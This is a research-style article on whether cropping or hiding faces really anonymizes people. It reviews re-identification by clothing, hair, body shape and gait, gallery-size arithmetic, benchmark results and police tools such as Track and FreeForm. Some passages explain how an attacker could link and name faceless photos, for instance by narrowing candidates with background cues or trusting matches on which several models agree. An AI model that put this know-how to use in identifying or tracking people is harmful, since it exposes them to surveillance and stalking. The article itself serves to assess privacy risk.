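# How well keeping the face out of frame protects people from being identified

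## What framing hides, and what counts as identifying someone

Framing-based anonymization means hiding who someone is by keeping their face out of the picture. The photographer tilts the camera down or stands behind the person, or an editor crops the file afterwards, without changing what remains in the frame. Doctors photograph skin conditions and schools photograph pupils this way, and researchers who train robots collect video from head-worn cameras, which almost never show the wearer's face. The people who publish this material often call it anonymous, and sometimes it is, depending on what the frame still shows and what information the viewer already has.

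The four common ways of keeping a face out of frame hide different things. A picture cropped at the neck still shows the torso, clothes and room. A shot from behind shows those as well as the hair and ears, and a video from behind also shows the person's gait, or way of walking. A close-up of a hand or knee leaves out most of the body and room but shows skin in far finer detail than a full-length picture does. First-person video comes from a camera worn by the person filming, whom researchers call the wearer. It records the wearer's hands, their home and whatever they turn towards, and the picture shakes with the movement of their head.

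*Safer Image Capture Practices Guide* (Beckman, Apps and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Australian schools frame photos to show hands at work, the backs of heads in an audience, or pupils from behind and above. It lists blurring and emojis separately, for cases where someone needs a close-up. Its stated aim is only to minimise personal information, and it also tells schools not to post large photo collections. *MotorSense* (2026), a set of first-person home videos with recordings of muscle activity, took more steps. Participants filmed alone, and the researchers removed GPS data and stray speech and blurred faces and other identifying content. Hands remain visible because the dataset would be of little use without them.

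Editing instead hides a chosen region of the image. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, mark that region with a mask. Masking out sets every pixel in the region to the same mid-grey. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Synthetic replacement uses a generative model to fill the region with a new face or a whole new body. *Imago Obscura* (2025) lists nine such techniques, including replacing a person with a few dots that show only their movement. An editor can apply any of them to a jacket, a tattoo or a street sign.

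*Assessing the Use of Face Swapping Methods as Face Anonymizers in Videos* (2025) lists cropping out the face, blurring and pixelation among the simplest anonymization methods. Cropping can hide a face better than blurring, because it leaves a face recognition system nothing to analyze, whereas Hukkelås and Lindseth note that a weak blur often leaves the person recognizable. But cropping out the face doesn't hide anything else in the picture. *ReGenHuman* (2026), which presents a method for replacing people in video, lists clothing, tattoos and background as identifying cues that remain when only the face is hidden. *HABIT* (2026), a set of robot-training videos with a human partner in every scene, treats body, clothing and gestures as identifiable. The people filmed consented on that basis, and their faces were also blurred. Because of such concerns, some researchers turn to full-body anonymization,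 which replaces or removes the whole figure.

### Four different results

People use "identify" for at least four results. Suppose somebody posts a photo of a runner, taken from behind.

Linking means connecting two records of the same person. For example, a viewer who sees the same patched running vest in two photos might conclude that both show the same runner, without knowing the runner's name.

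Naming ties a record to a real-world identity. The second photo turns out to sit on a running club's page, with a caption.

Inferring an attribute means learning something about a person that is also true of many others. Grey hair and a surgical scar on one knee suggest an age and a medical history, but thousands of people would fit that description.

A recognizable bridge in the background shows where a runner was, and perhaps where they train every Sunday, even if the photo reveals nothing else about them.

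Linking sounds like the mildest of these but often does the most damage, because if one photo in a linked set identifies the person, for example through its caption, they are identified in all of them. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats linkability as one of two signs that a person is identifiable. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes from the regulator's guidance that someone can be identifiable even if nobody knows their name.

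In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw similar distinctions for first-person video, which they believe gives wearers a "false sense of privacy". They treat gender, race and age as multiple-choice questions with two or three options each, and identity and place as searches through a collection of videos. Scores on the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would be right half the time on a two-option question but would almost never find the right person in a large collection.

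### How a matching system works

Re-identification, or re-ID, is the research field that studies linking, which means finding other pictures of the same person, with or without learning their name. The picture to be matched is the query, and the collection to search is the gallery.

The software first finds the person in the query and cuts out a box around them. A trained model turns the contents of the box into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training pushes the model to produce similar lists for pictures of one person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To compare two lists a and b, a common choice is cosine similarity:

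similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This score equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it drops as they diverge. The system computes it between the query and every gallery picture, then sorts the gallery by score. It can then return the top person whatever the score, or only if the score passes a threshold (Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues, 2026, *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*).

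No step in this procedure requires a face. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on protecting bystanders from smart glasses, lists clothing, body shape, posture and silhouette as cues that existing systems already use. If the box around the person includes some of the room behind them, the room can affect the embedding too.

Researchers mostly report two scores. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked gallery picture shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) also accounts for the rest of the ranked list. For each query, researchers go down the list and, at each picture of the right person, note what share of the pictures so far have been right. They then average those shares. If the gallery holds three pictures of the right person, at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, which average 0.6. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all queries.

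Rank-1 and mAP can differ a lot. In *MINER* (2026), one model scored 93.8% rank-1 and 67.7% mAP on the same test, so it nearly always ranked a correct picture first but placed many other correct pictures further down. Rank-1 matters to someone who only wants a name, since one correct match may be enough, while mAP matters to someone who wants a record of everywhere the person has been.

Both scores usually come from closed-set tests, in which the tester knows that the person is in the gallery. Open-set tests are much harder because the person may not be there, and the system has to be able to return nobody. Yao and colleagues tested a body-recognition model called CAL on LTCC, a benchmark with 75 test people photographed in different outfits. Its rank-1 accuracy was 74.4%. When they set the threshold so that only 1% of searches for absent people returned anyone, the model missed about 60%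 of the people who were present. Their best combination of four models missed 29%, although that figure varied widely between test runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

In an open-set search, the person may not be in the gallery. If they aren't, every candidate the system returns is wrong, as Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) connects this mistake to false arrests after police face searches.

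Thresholds also work poorly on photos unlike those used to set them. Pangelinan and colleagues fixed one using good mugshots and then degraded the query photos. The share of enrolled people whom the system recognized as enrolled fell below 2%. But they also ran ten separately trained copies of the face model and kept only the cases where all ten returned the same person. That person was the right one 97–100% of the time, even with the worst photos. These numbers are for faces and won't carry over to headless torsos, but the method might. It would give an attacker without a reliable threshold another way to decide which matches to trust.

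An attacker can also know from another source that the person is in the collection. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), a paper on medical records, makes this argument about unique matches in general. A unique match in a sample might be a coincidence, because the target could be someone outside the sample who resembles the person matched. Knowing that the target is in the sample rules this out. With a faceless photo set, for example, an attacker might know that a neighbour took part in the study.

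### Who might be looking

Researchers use "attacker" for anyone who tries to identify a person, whatever the motive. Four kinds matter here, and they differ in what they have to work with.

The data holder has the originals, and *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) shows how much this helps through the design of its tests. The usual test matches an anonymized frame against the original of the same moment, where pose, viewpoint and background all agree. A harder test takes queries from the first 40% of a clip and the gallery from the last 40%, so the attacker has to recognize the person at a different moment. A cropped photo is even easier to match than the frames in the usual test, because it is an exact piece of the original and a search for identical pixels will find the match without a recognition model. Anyone who steals the originals or receives them by accident can do the same.

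An acquaintance trying to identify someone has no software, but has very few people to choose from. They know the person's jacket, kitchen tiles and way of holding a pen, and may know who was in the building that day. The benchmarks above do not measure how well acquaintances can identify people, but regulators have considered this risk for some time. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, warns in *Recordings made as part of a patient's care* that "apparently insignificant details" may be enough to identify a patient.

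Platforms hold many photos in which users have already tagged each other. In *Faceless Person Recognition*, Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016) built a system to test how much such tags help identify people in untagged photos. They used Flickr albums covering several hundred people, with about ten tagged photos of each. The system first guesses who is in each photo from the head, body and scene. It then compares pairs of untagged photos from the same album, and if two people look alike, it becomes more likely to give them the same name. Someone whose head is hidden in one photo can therefore be identified through another photo in which it is visible.

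Oh and colleagues also varied the number of tagged photos per person. With heads visible and photos from the same event, where a person's clothes and surroundings stay the same, the first stage alone was right 91.5% of the time with ten tagged photos and 69.9% with an average of 1.25. Recognition gets much harder across events, where clothes and surroundings change. A platform can also retrain its models on pictures with hidden heads, as these researchers did, which is why *MIRAGE* says a test against a fixed recognizer is liable to understate the leak.

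A stranger starts with the picture, a web search and a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that takes pictures and text and answers in text. The weakest attacker in *EgoPrivacy* is similar: anyone with access to a general-purpose model and no training data. A determined stranger can also learn what the target's acquaintances know. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the "motivated intruder" that organisations should plan for as a reasonably competent person with access to the internet and libraries, who might question people who know the target or advertise to find them.

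### Why the size of the gallery decides so much

These attackers differ mainly in how many people they have to choose between, and some arithmetic shows how much that matters. Suppose a matcher correctly accepts 80% of comparisons between two pictures of the same person (its true match rate) and wrongly accepts 0.1% of comparisons between different people (its false match rate).

Suppose a matcher searches a gallery of 10,000 people, one of whom is the person in the photo. It returns the right person 80% of the time, and it also returns 0.1% of the 9,999 wrong people, or about 10. On average, 0.8 of the 10.8 people it returns are right, or about 7%. If the photo's background shows a particular workplace with 50 staff, the same matcher can search only those 50. It then returns an average of 0.05 of the 49 wrong people, so about 94% of the people it returns are right (0.8 out of 0.85).

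In general, with N people in the gallery, a true match rate T and a false match rate F:

share of matches that are right ≈ T / (T + (N − 1) × F)

The 80% is on the generous side for pictures without a usable face. FarSight, the whole-body recognition system in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), worked on video shot from long distances or steep angles. At the same 0.1% false match rate it accepted 83.1% of true pairs when the face was visible. When the face was unusable it accepted 65.0% using all its cues together, 61.2% using gait alone and 47.8% using body shape alone. Putting 65% into the formula barely changes the answer:

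| People in the gallery | Wrong people who match, on average | Share right, true match rate 80% | Share right, true match rate 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 89% | 87% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 94% | 93% |

The calculation assumes that the person is in the gallery and that the false match rate stays the same when the gallery shrinks. Either assumption may not hold. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the person is among the 50 staff, the share of matches that are correct drops from 94% to about 62%. The false match rate may also be higher among people who share a workplace, because they may wear the same uniform and be harder to tell apart by clothing. At a false match rate of 2%, only 45% of matches in the 50-person gallery would be correct.

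A large gallery doesn't protect everybody in it, because an attacker can demand a higher score before accepting a match. *TransFIRA+* (2026) includes results for a body-only matcher that accepts about 59% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a thousand, 33% at one in ten thousand, and 8.5% at one in a million. If those rates carry over to the gallery of 10,000, about nine in ten matches at the strictest setting would be right, though the attacker would find fewer than one target in ten. That is little use to somebody looking for one particular person, but somebody with a thousand faceless photos who doesn't mind which people they identify could name about eighty.

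Rank-1 accuracy falls with gallery size too, so a score from a small test can greatly overstate accuracy in a larger gallery. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) fitted a two-parameter model to 476 accuracy curves. Its forecasts for galleries ten times larger than those measured were typically off by about 5 percentage points. In their example, a technique identifies 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000, and the model forecasts about 21% in a gallery of 10,000.

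Other work suggests that accuracy falls more slowly as galleries grow. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a face-recognition study in which rank-1 accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the gallery doubled, from 1,000 to 64,000 people. Extending that log-linear pattern from Rocher and colleagues' two starting points would give 61% at 10,000, where their own model gives 21%. Rocher and colleagues tested log-linear fits across their curves and found large errors, so their forecast looks safer for an unfamiliar technique. But face recognition scales unusually well and may follow something close to the log-linear pattern. Under either forecast, the re-ID benchmarks that Yao and colleagues used have galleries of only 54 to 151 people, so their rank-1 scores are a poor guide to how well a search through a city would work.

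Matching people by their bodies is easier in a group the size of an office than in a large population, and other cues can narrow a large population to that size. Say a street sign narrows 10,000 candidates to the one in twenty who live in that district, which leaves 500. If build and approximate age fit one in ten of those, 50 remain. Neither cue comes close to identifying anyone alone, but if the two are roughly independent, together they leave a group small enough for a mediocre body matcher to be right nine times in ten.

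Location records can single people out without any picture. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimate that four known points, each a rough place and time, would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The lower bound they could prove is 22% with four points and 87% with five. A photo with a recognizable background supplies one such point if its date is known, for example from a caption or upload time.

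## Pictures from the same day: clothing and general appearance

A photo cropped at the neck shows mostly clothing. People usually wear one outfit all day, so a yellow dress is good evidence that two photos from the same wedding show the same guest, but much weaker evidence when the photos were taken a month apart. In 2016, Oh and colleagues measured recognition in both situations. Theirs was, to their knowledge, the first test of a trainable system that uses the whole body to recognize people with hidden heads.

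### Photo albums with the heads blacked out

The Flickr albums came from PIPA (People In Photo Albums), a set of about 40,000 pictures of about 2,000 people at weddings, at conferences and on holiday. Annotators had drawn a box around each person's head and recorded who it was, even when the person had their back to the camera. The main test covered 581 people. For each person, the system had about ten tagged photos and had to identify them in about ten untagged ones, choosing from all 581. To hide a head, the researchers filled its box with black or white, or blurred it about as heavily as YouTube blurs faces.

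The system makes its first guess about a picture by running 17 versions of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Each version specializes in the head, the body, the whole scene or a trait such as age or hair length. They turn the picture into about 70,000 numbers, and a classifier for each person scores how well those numbers match that person.

It then combines these guesses with its comparisons between pictures, by looking for the set of names with the highest total:

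total = (average fit of each picture to its name) + α × (average match between pictures, counting only pairs with the same name)

The match is a second network's estimate of the probability that two pictures show the same person, and α sets how much the matches count. Suppose a woman in a green raincoat has her head blacked out in one photo and visible in another from the same album. On the first photo alone, the system gives 0.30 to Anna and 0.35 to Beth, so it would pick Beth. On the second, it gives 0.90 to Anna and 0.05 to Beth. The raincoats look alike, so the match is 0.8. If we add these scores, naming her Anna in both photos gives 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.8 = 2.0. Naming her Beth in the first and Anna in the second gives only 0.35 + 0.90 = 1.25, because the match counts only when both photos get the same name. The system therefore identifies Anna in the first photo because her face is visible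 in the second.

The researchers ignored matches scoring below 0.5 because many of them were wrong. Without this rule, accuracy on their development set fell from 91.8% to 67.3%.

These are the final test results:

| Heads | Same event (581 people) | Different events (199 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| All blurred | 79.2% | 36.0% |
| All blacked out | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| Always guessing the most photographed person | 0.8% | 2.0% |

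Blacking out the head is the closest of these to cropping at the neck, since it removes the hair as well as the face. At the same event, the system recognized people about 90 times as often as guessing would. Across events it did about 12 times as well as guessing, which is much weaker, especially as it had only 199 people to choose from. If a person hid their head in only one photo and left it visible in the others, accuracy across events was 35.0%, against 19.6% for the first stage alone, which didn't compare that photo with others in its album.

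In this final test too, more tagged photos improved accuracy. With visible heads, going from an average of 1.25 per person to ten raised it from 56.8% to 86.4% at the same event, and from 31.9% to 51.1% across events. Extra photos help much less when heads are blacked out and the clothes are different. In the first stage's results on the development set, the same increase raised accuracy from 57.3% to 80.9% at the same event, but only from 11.4% to 14.7% across events. Presumably the system learns mostly the outfit from a photo with the head blacked out.

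The experiment was easier than a real search because it was a closed-set test and people had drawn the boxes around the heads correctly. But it used AlexNet, which is very old, and the researchers ignored timestamps, locations and comments, which is why they call their results a lower bound on the loss of privacy. An attacker today would have better networks and could use the information these researchers left out.

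### Clothes, hair and near-duplicate photos

*Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by the same group, shows how much of the same-event score came from nearly identical photos. The group shrank each head to a blurry 40 × 40 thumbnail and compared thumbnails pixel by pixel, with no learning. This was right 33.8% of the time, which is only possible if the tagged and untagged photos include shots taken seconds apart. They then divided the photos in three ways that made recognition harder: by album, by date, and by day with a visible change in the person or the occasion.

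| What the system used | Original test | Different albums | Earlier and later photos | Different days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body, head included | 69.6% | 59.3% | 44.9% | 20.4% |
| Box around the head | 76.4% | 67.5% | 57.1% | 36.5% |
| Face-recognition model | 68.1% | 65.5% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| Thumbnail of the head | 33.8% | 27.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |

The face-recognition model's accuracy barely drops when time passes between photos, while accuracy from the body box falls by more than two thirds. Near-duplicates inflate accuracy on the original test, but I wouldn't dismiss them as an artefact, because people do take bursts of photos. If a school releases one frame cropped at the neck and a parent posts the next frame uncropped, matching the two is easy.

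Hair also helps identify people, which matters for shots from behind. On the development set, recognition was correct 83.9% of the time using a box around the whole head and 74.5% using a box around the face alone. The researchers attributed the difference to the hair and the background around the face. In about a third of PIPA's pictures, a face detector found no face, mostly because the person had turned away or something covered their face. The best 2017 system still recognized about 80% of these people in the original test, but only about 20% when the pictures came from different days. Even when it had learned a person from front-facing photos only, it recognized them in roughly 40% of the pictures with no detected face in the original test.

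According to the 2016 paper, having no tagged photos from the same event is safer than blacking out every head at that event. The recognition score was 51.1% for a visible head on another day and 71.3% for a hidden head at the same event. This advice holds up less well now for people who show their faces, because adding a proper face recognizer in 2017 raised the different-day score to 70.6%, and face recognition has improved a great deal since. For people whose heads never appear, photos from the same event are still the main danger.

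### Blurring faces in street-camera pictures

Pedestrian datasets provide a second line of evidence. Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020), in *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, took five of them and blurred every face that a detector could find. Market-1501 shows 1,501 people filmed by six cameras outside a campus supermarket, and DukeMTMC-reID shows 1,404 people on the Duke University campus. The researchers tested six re-ID models on the original pictures, then on the blurred ones, and then on the blurred ones again after training fresh copies of the models on blurred pictures. These are the mAP scores on the two best-known datasets:

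| Model | Market-1501: original | Blurred | Blurred, retrained | DukeMTMC: original | Blurred | Blurred, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | 72.8 | 71.7 | 72.9 | 66.3 | 64.4 | 65.4 |
| MLFN | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.7 |
| HACNN | 67.4 | 66.5 | 66.6 | 57.4 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Resnet50Mid | 72.9 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 61.8 |
| MuDeep | 44.9 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 34.4 | 34.8 |
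| BoT | 94.1 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 88.6 |

Across all the models and datasets, blurring faces lowered mAP by an average of 1.39 points, and retraining cut the loss to 0.63. The largest drop was for BoT on airport footage, from 62.3 to 56.4, and retraining brought the score back up to 61.1. But BoT's score on CUHK03, a Hong Kong campus dataset, rose from 58.4 to 67.9 with faces blurred, for no obvious reason.

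Retraining probably works because the blur itself causes much of the damage. When a model has been trained only on sharp faces, a blurred one shifts the embedding slightly. Retraining teaches it to ignore the blur and rely on the rest of the image. The faces also had little detail to begin with. In VIPeR, one of the five datasets, the average detected face was about 16 pixels wide. When the researchers erased the faces on Market-1501 completely, BoT still scored 93.4. Their detector missed roughly one face in ten on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC, so the true loss may be slightly larger than the table shows.

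Dietlmeier and colleagues concluded that publishers can safely anonymize datasets by blurring faces, and they hoped this would allow the release of data that privacy concerns had held back. Their results show that blurred data remains useful for re-ID research. But re-ID accuracy also measures how well pictures of the same person can be linked. After retraining, BoT's rank-1 accuracy on the blurred DukeMTMC pictures was 90.3%, so anyone with one blurred picture of a pedestrian could find another picture of the same pedestrian about nine times out of ten. Blurring gives some protection, because a blurred face is of little use in a face search engine. On the ICO's linkability criterion, though, the blurred datasets do about as badly as the originals.

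Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues (2024), in *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire*, also found that blurring faces reduces accuracy only slightly, using footage from Iran and Iraq. They then compared a face recognizer with a body-matching model on cases in which the face was clearly visible. The body model was more accurate, and combining the two was slightly worse than using the body model alone. At the distance of a surveillance camera, then, the software hardly uses the face, so hiding it makes little difference.

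### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Standard re-ID benchmarks show people in the same clothes throughout, and the best models score close to the maximum on the most popular one, Market-1501. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5% rank-1 and 92.5% mAP on it, and BoT had already reached 95.5% rank-1 in the 2020 tests. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) describes Market-1501 as the easier test because its pictures are fairly sharp and its viewpoints clear. On MSMT17, which has 4,101 people, 15 cameras and changing weather, the *Thinking Before Matching* model scores 86.8% rank-1. On CUHK03 it scores 87.7%, compared with 61.1% for the best of the six models tested in 2020, although the two papers may have split the data differently.

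These scores depend on people wearing different clothes. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues trained and tested the SOLIDER model on their own dataset, which includes religious processions where most people wear black. Its rank-1 accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 96.6% on Market-1501. Different cameras and lighting must explain some of that drop. But a second model, CLIP-ReID, was right for 68.3% of the men and only 45.6% of the women in the same footage, and training it on equal numbers of men and women did not close the gap. The researchers attribute this to hijabs and modest dress, which leave fewer distinctive features visible.

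The scores also depend on the model having trained on pictures from the same cameras. When the same team trained SOLIDER on Market-1501 and tested it on MSMT17, rank-1 accuracy fell from 80.4% to 34.7%. On the team's own dataset, the Market-trained version scored 8.8%. A stranger who runs a ready-made model on someone's holiday photos should expect accuracy well below 95%.

Combining cues may narrow that gap. *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (Fernando, Dombawala and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop's graphics chip. It first compares people by embedding, which was enough for 68.4% of the Market-1501 queries. For the harder ones, a VLM describes each person's clothes and the system compares the descriptions, plus faces if any are visible. In one example, the VLM described the same top as a sweatshirt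 in one picture and a jacket in another, and the system still found the right person. The system reached 90.5% rank-1 on DukeMTMC with no training on that dataset, while the two Market-trained models that Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues tried there got about 70%. The difference is large enough that I'd like to see someone else reproduce the result.

### Searching by description

An attacker may be able to search with a written description instead of a picture. In text-based search, a model places descriptions and pictures in the same embedding space, so that "woman in a red coat with a white bag" is close to pictures that fit. *Towards Robust Text-to-Image Person Retrieval* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to reword each description several times and averages the results, so that the choice of words matters less. The paper's best system ranked the right person first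 for 78.5% of descriptions on CUHK-PEDES, a benchmark of about 40,000 pedestrian pictures, and for 70.5% and 73.8% on two other benchmarks. The best 2022 method it compares scored about 65% on CUHK-PEDES. Most of the improvement since then comes from better underlying models, and rewording adds only about half a percentage point on CUHK-PEDES.

A witness's description from memory would presumably be worse than those in a benchmark. Still, this kind of search suits an acquaintance, who may remember exactly what someone wore to a party.

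### Police tools that leave out the face

Police forces already use software of this sort. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) describes Track, made by the video-analytics company Veritone. Track has 400 customers, including police departments and universities across the US. An investigator chooses attributes such as body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. Track finds people who match and can assemble a timeline of one person's movements across cameras. Agencies can add footage from police body cameras, drones, YouTube and private doorbells. In May 2025 Track worked only on recorded video, though Veritone's chief executive said live video was less than a year away. He also said that Track was meant to help where police are not allowed to track faces, and that it works when a face is out of view.

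Veritone based Track on technology from a university spin-off that it acquired in 2022, according to Queen Mary University of London. Biometric Update reports that Veritone advertises Track as a way to follow people across videos without any personally identifiable information. The Marshall Project (2025) notes that Track escapes most facial recognition laws because it does not rely on biometric data. Those laws generally cover features that stay the same, like faces and fingerprints, but body size is harder to classify.

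Flock, which runs a large network of licence-plate cameras in the US, offers a similar tool called FreeForm, which lets police search for people as well as vehicles by their visual characteristics (Chemello, 2026, *Surprise, Surprise*). In September 2026 Flock's chief executive wrote to a US Senate committee that it is "possible to search for humans" in the company's images (Crimmins, 2026, *How do you solve a problem like Flock?*). At the time, Flock's website said its cameras were not designed to search for people. The company explained that customers can search for the presence of people in images from its cameras that don't read plates, and that this involves no biometric template, meaning no stored measurements of a particular body.

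A search for a red jacket and a black backpack returns everyone who fits, whereas a timeline is meant to follow one person from one video to the next. The timeline is much easier to get wrong, and MIT Technology Review's report on Track contains no accuracy figures.

### From a link to a name

Clothing alone rarely identifies anyone, because a stranger who sees a yellow dress needs another picture of it with a name attached. Suppose a wedding had 200 guests and a friend's album tags 120 of them. A system that correctly identifies 90% of the tagged guests from photos that leave out the head would identify 108 of the 200 guests. If it always gave an answer, it would misidentify the other 92, including all 80 untagged guests.

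The risk depends heavily on what other pictures exist from the same day. Waiting a year to release a photo from an event doesn't help much, because other guests' pictures will still show the same dress. A photo taken on an ordinary day, when nobody else took pictures, may be hard to link to anything by clothing alone.

Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave MIT Technology Review the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. Clothing can link pictures of that person taken on different days almost as well as pictures taken on the same day. Uniforms make matching harder. If a picture shows thirty pupils from behind in identical jumpers, the jumpers do very little to distinguish them, but their hair, shoes and bags may still tell them apart, particularly to a classmate.

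## Pictures from different days: body shape and gait

When people change clothes, a matcher has to rely on their bodies. Height, build and leg length stay much the same from month to month, and so does the way someone stands or walks. Oh and colleagues' system still identified about a quarter of people correctly across events with every head blacked out. That gives a rough idea of how often an attacker could succeed this way, though some of the correct matches probably came from clothes that people wore on both occasions.

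In *Unconstrained Body Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Myers, Hill and colleagues (2025) list some reasons why bodies are harder to compare than faces. Limbs move and people bend, so the outline keeps changing. A winter coat hides a build that running gear shows. Skin texture, which helps a great deal with faces, is mostly covered by clothes. They treat body shape as evidence that can support or rule out an uncertain match, even when it doesn't point to one person. For someone trying to work out which of 50 colleagues is in a photo, ruling out 45 of them may be enough.

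### How a model learns to ignore clothes

Matching people across changes of clothes is called cloth-changing re-ID. A model trained on ordinary re-ID pictures learns to compare clothes, because they are the easiest way to tell pedestrians apart. Researchers therefore try to make clothes an unreliable cue during training.

One method is to choose the training pictures carefully. Myers and colleagues used sets of three: an anchor picture, another picture of the same person, and a picture of somebody else. A common form of the penalty is

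loss = max(0, d(anchor, same person) − d(anchor, other person) + margin)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and the margin is a small constant. In each batch, the training picks the other person whose embedding is closest to the anchor's. Suppose the anchor shows a man in a blue anorak. The same-person picture shows him in a suit, and the third picture shows a different man in a blue anorak. A model that compares anoraks gets a large penalty, and it can reduce the penalty only by finding something that the anorak picture and the suit picture share. This works only if the training data show people in several outfits. Four of the nine datasets that Myers and colleagues combined do, and those four supply well over half of the 1.9 million pictures.

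Another method is to black out part of the clothing in the picture. *MSP-ReID* (2026) describes a procedure that marks which pixels belong to clothing, keeps a random share of them and turns the rest black. If it kept 30%, for instance, about 70% of a jumper would turn black while the head, hands and background stayed the same. Earlier methods removed the clothes entirely, which also removed useful information about the body's build. *Identity-aware Feature Decoupling Learning for Clothing-change Person Re-identification* (2025) describes two networks that train side by side. One gets the normal picture, and the other gets a version that keeps the head and the body's outline but no clothing colours. The second network's results steer the first towards the same regions.

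*DIFFER* (2025) presents a model that uses written descriptions during training to help separate features that identify the person from features such as clothing. After training, the model compares embeddings in the usual way and needs no text.

Training a model to ignore clothes with these methods also trains it to look at the head, which a crop at the neck removes. *MSP-ReID* lists face, limbs and shape as the cues the model should use instead, and the two-network method deliberately preserves the head. *MSP-ReID* also tries to make the model less dependent on hairstyle, since people can change their hair almost as easily as a jacket.

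### Scores on PRCC, LTCC and CHIRLA

In the cloth-changing version of a re-ID test, the gallery has no picture of the person in the clothes they wear in the query. For PRCC, a common benchmark, two cameras recorded each person in one outfit, and a third recorded the same person in another outfit on another day. On the LTCC benchmark, the CAL model reached 74.4% rank-1 in Yao and colleagues' closed-set test. The newer DIFFER model scores only 58.2% on LTCC, probably because CAL's score includes matches between pictures with the same clothes.

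SapiensID takes a different approach from DIFFER by combining face and body recognition in one model, according to Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) in *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*. Its developers trained it on a very large collection of identity-labeled web pictures showing people in many poses and at many sizes. It has no component designed specifically for body structure, and it uses the face whenever it is visible.

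Dominguez-Dager and colleagues ran both models on CHIRLA, a set of recordings of 22 people in an office over seven months. Seven cameras filmed them, and they changed clothes between sessions. Neither model had trained on CHIRLA. The table adds the models' published scores on PRCC and LTCC, all as mAP:

| Test | SapiensID | DIFFER |
|---|---|---|
| PRCC, changed clothes | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| LTCC, changed clothes | 17.8% | 31.6% |
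| CHIRLA, different days | 35.0% | 31.2% |
| CHIRLA, different days, several cameras | 46.6% | 48.5% |
| CHIRLA, same session, several cameras | 57.9% | 53.8% |
| CHIRLA, same session, person leaves and returns | 61.2% | 55.5% |

SapiensID leads by 8 points on PRCC and trails by 14 on LTCC. On CHIRLA it is ahead in three of four tests, but with only 22 people the researchers could not be sure that its average lead in rank-1 was real. Calling a model "the best" at cloth-changing re-ID therefore means little without naming the benchmark. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues think the ranking changes because the models rely on different cues. If SapiensID relies heavily on faces, it should do best where faces are clear. That may explain its lead on PRCC, but nobody has shown that it does.

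The scores are low in absolute terms. In the "different days" test, SapiensID put the right person first for 35.5% of queries and DIFFER for 30.9%, with at most 22 people to choose from. DIFFER's clothing-specific module also added only about 3.5 percentage points to the rank-1 accuracy of its underlying network, raising it from 54.6% to 58.2% on LTCC and from 65.1% to 68.5% on PRCC.

An attacker can run both models and use their agreement to decide which matches to believe. On CHIRLA, their top matches were different people for 60% of queries, but when both models picked the same person, they were right 75% of the time, far above either model's average. Agreement between ten face models served the same purpose in Pangelinan and colleagues' test, so the method seems to work more generally. It worked less well on the hardest test, "different days", where the two models agreed on only a quarter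 of queries and were right on 64% of those. Adding the two models' scores raised average rank-1 accuracy from 51.4% to 55.0%, and using a VLM to re-order their candidates raised it further.

A larger benchmark shows how much of ordinary re-ID accuracy comes from clothes. AT-USTC has about 400,000 pictures of 270 people in 710 outfits, half of them from infrared cameras. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *Beyond Visual Cues*, collected rank-1 scores for earlier models on its 135 test people. These are the daytime results:

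| Model | Designed for changed clothes? | Short gap between pictures | Long gap, changed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoT | No | 89.3% | 32.2% |
| TransReID | No | 93.6% | 34.2% |
| CLIP-ReID | No | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| CAL | Yes | 94.5% | 31.8% |
| AIM | Yes | 94.2% | 30.4% |

Accuracy falls by more than half for every model, and the two models designed for changed clothes do slightly worse than the others.

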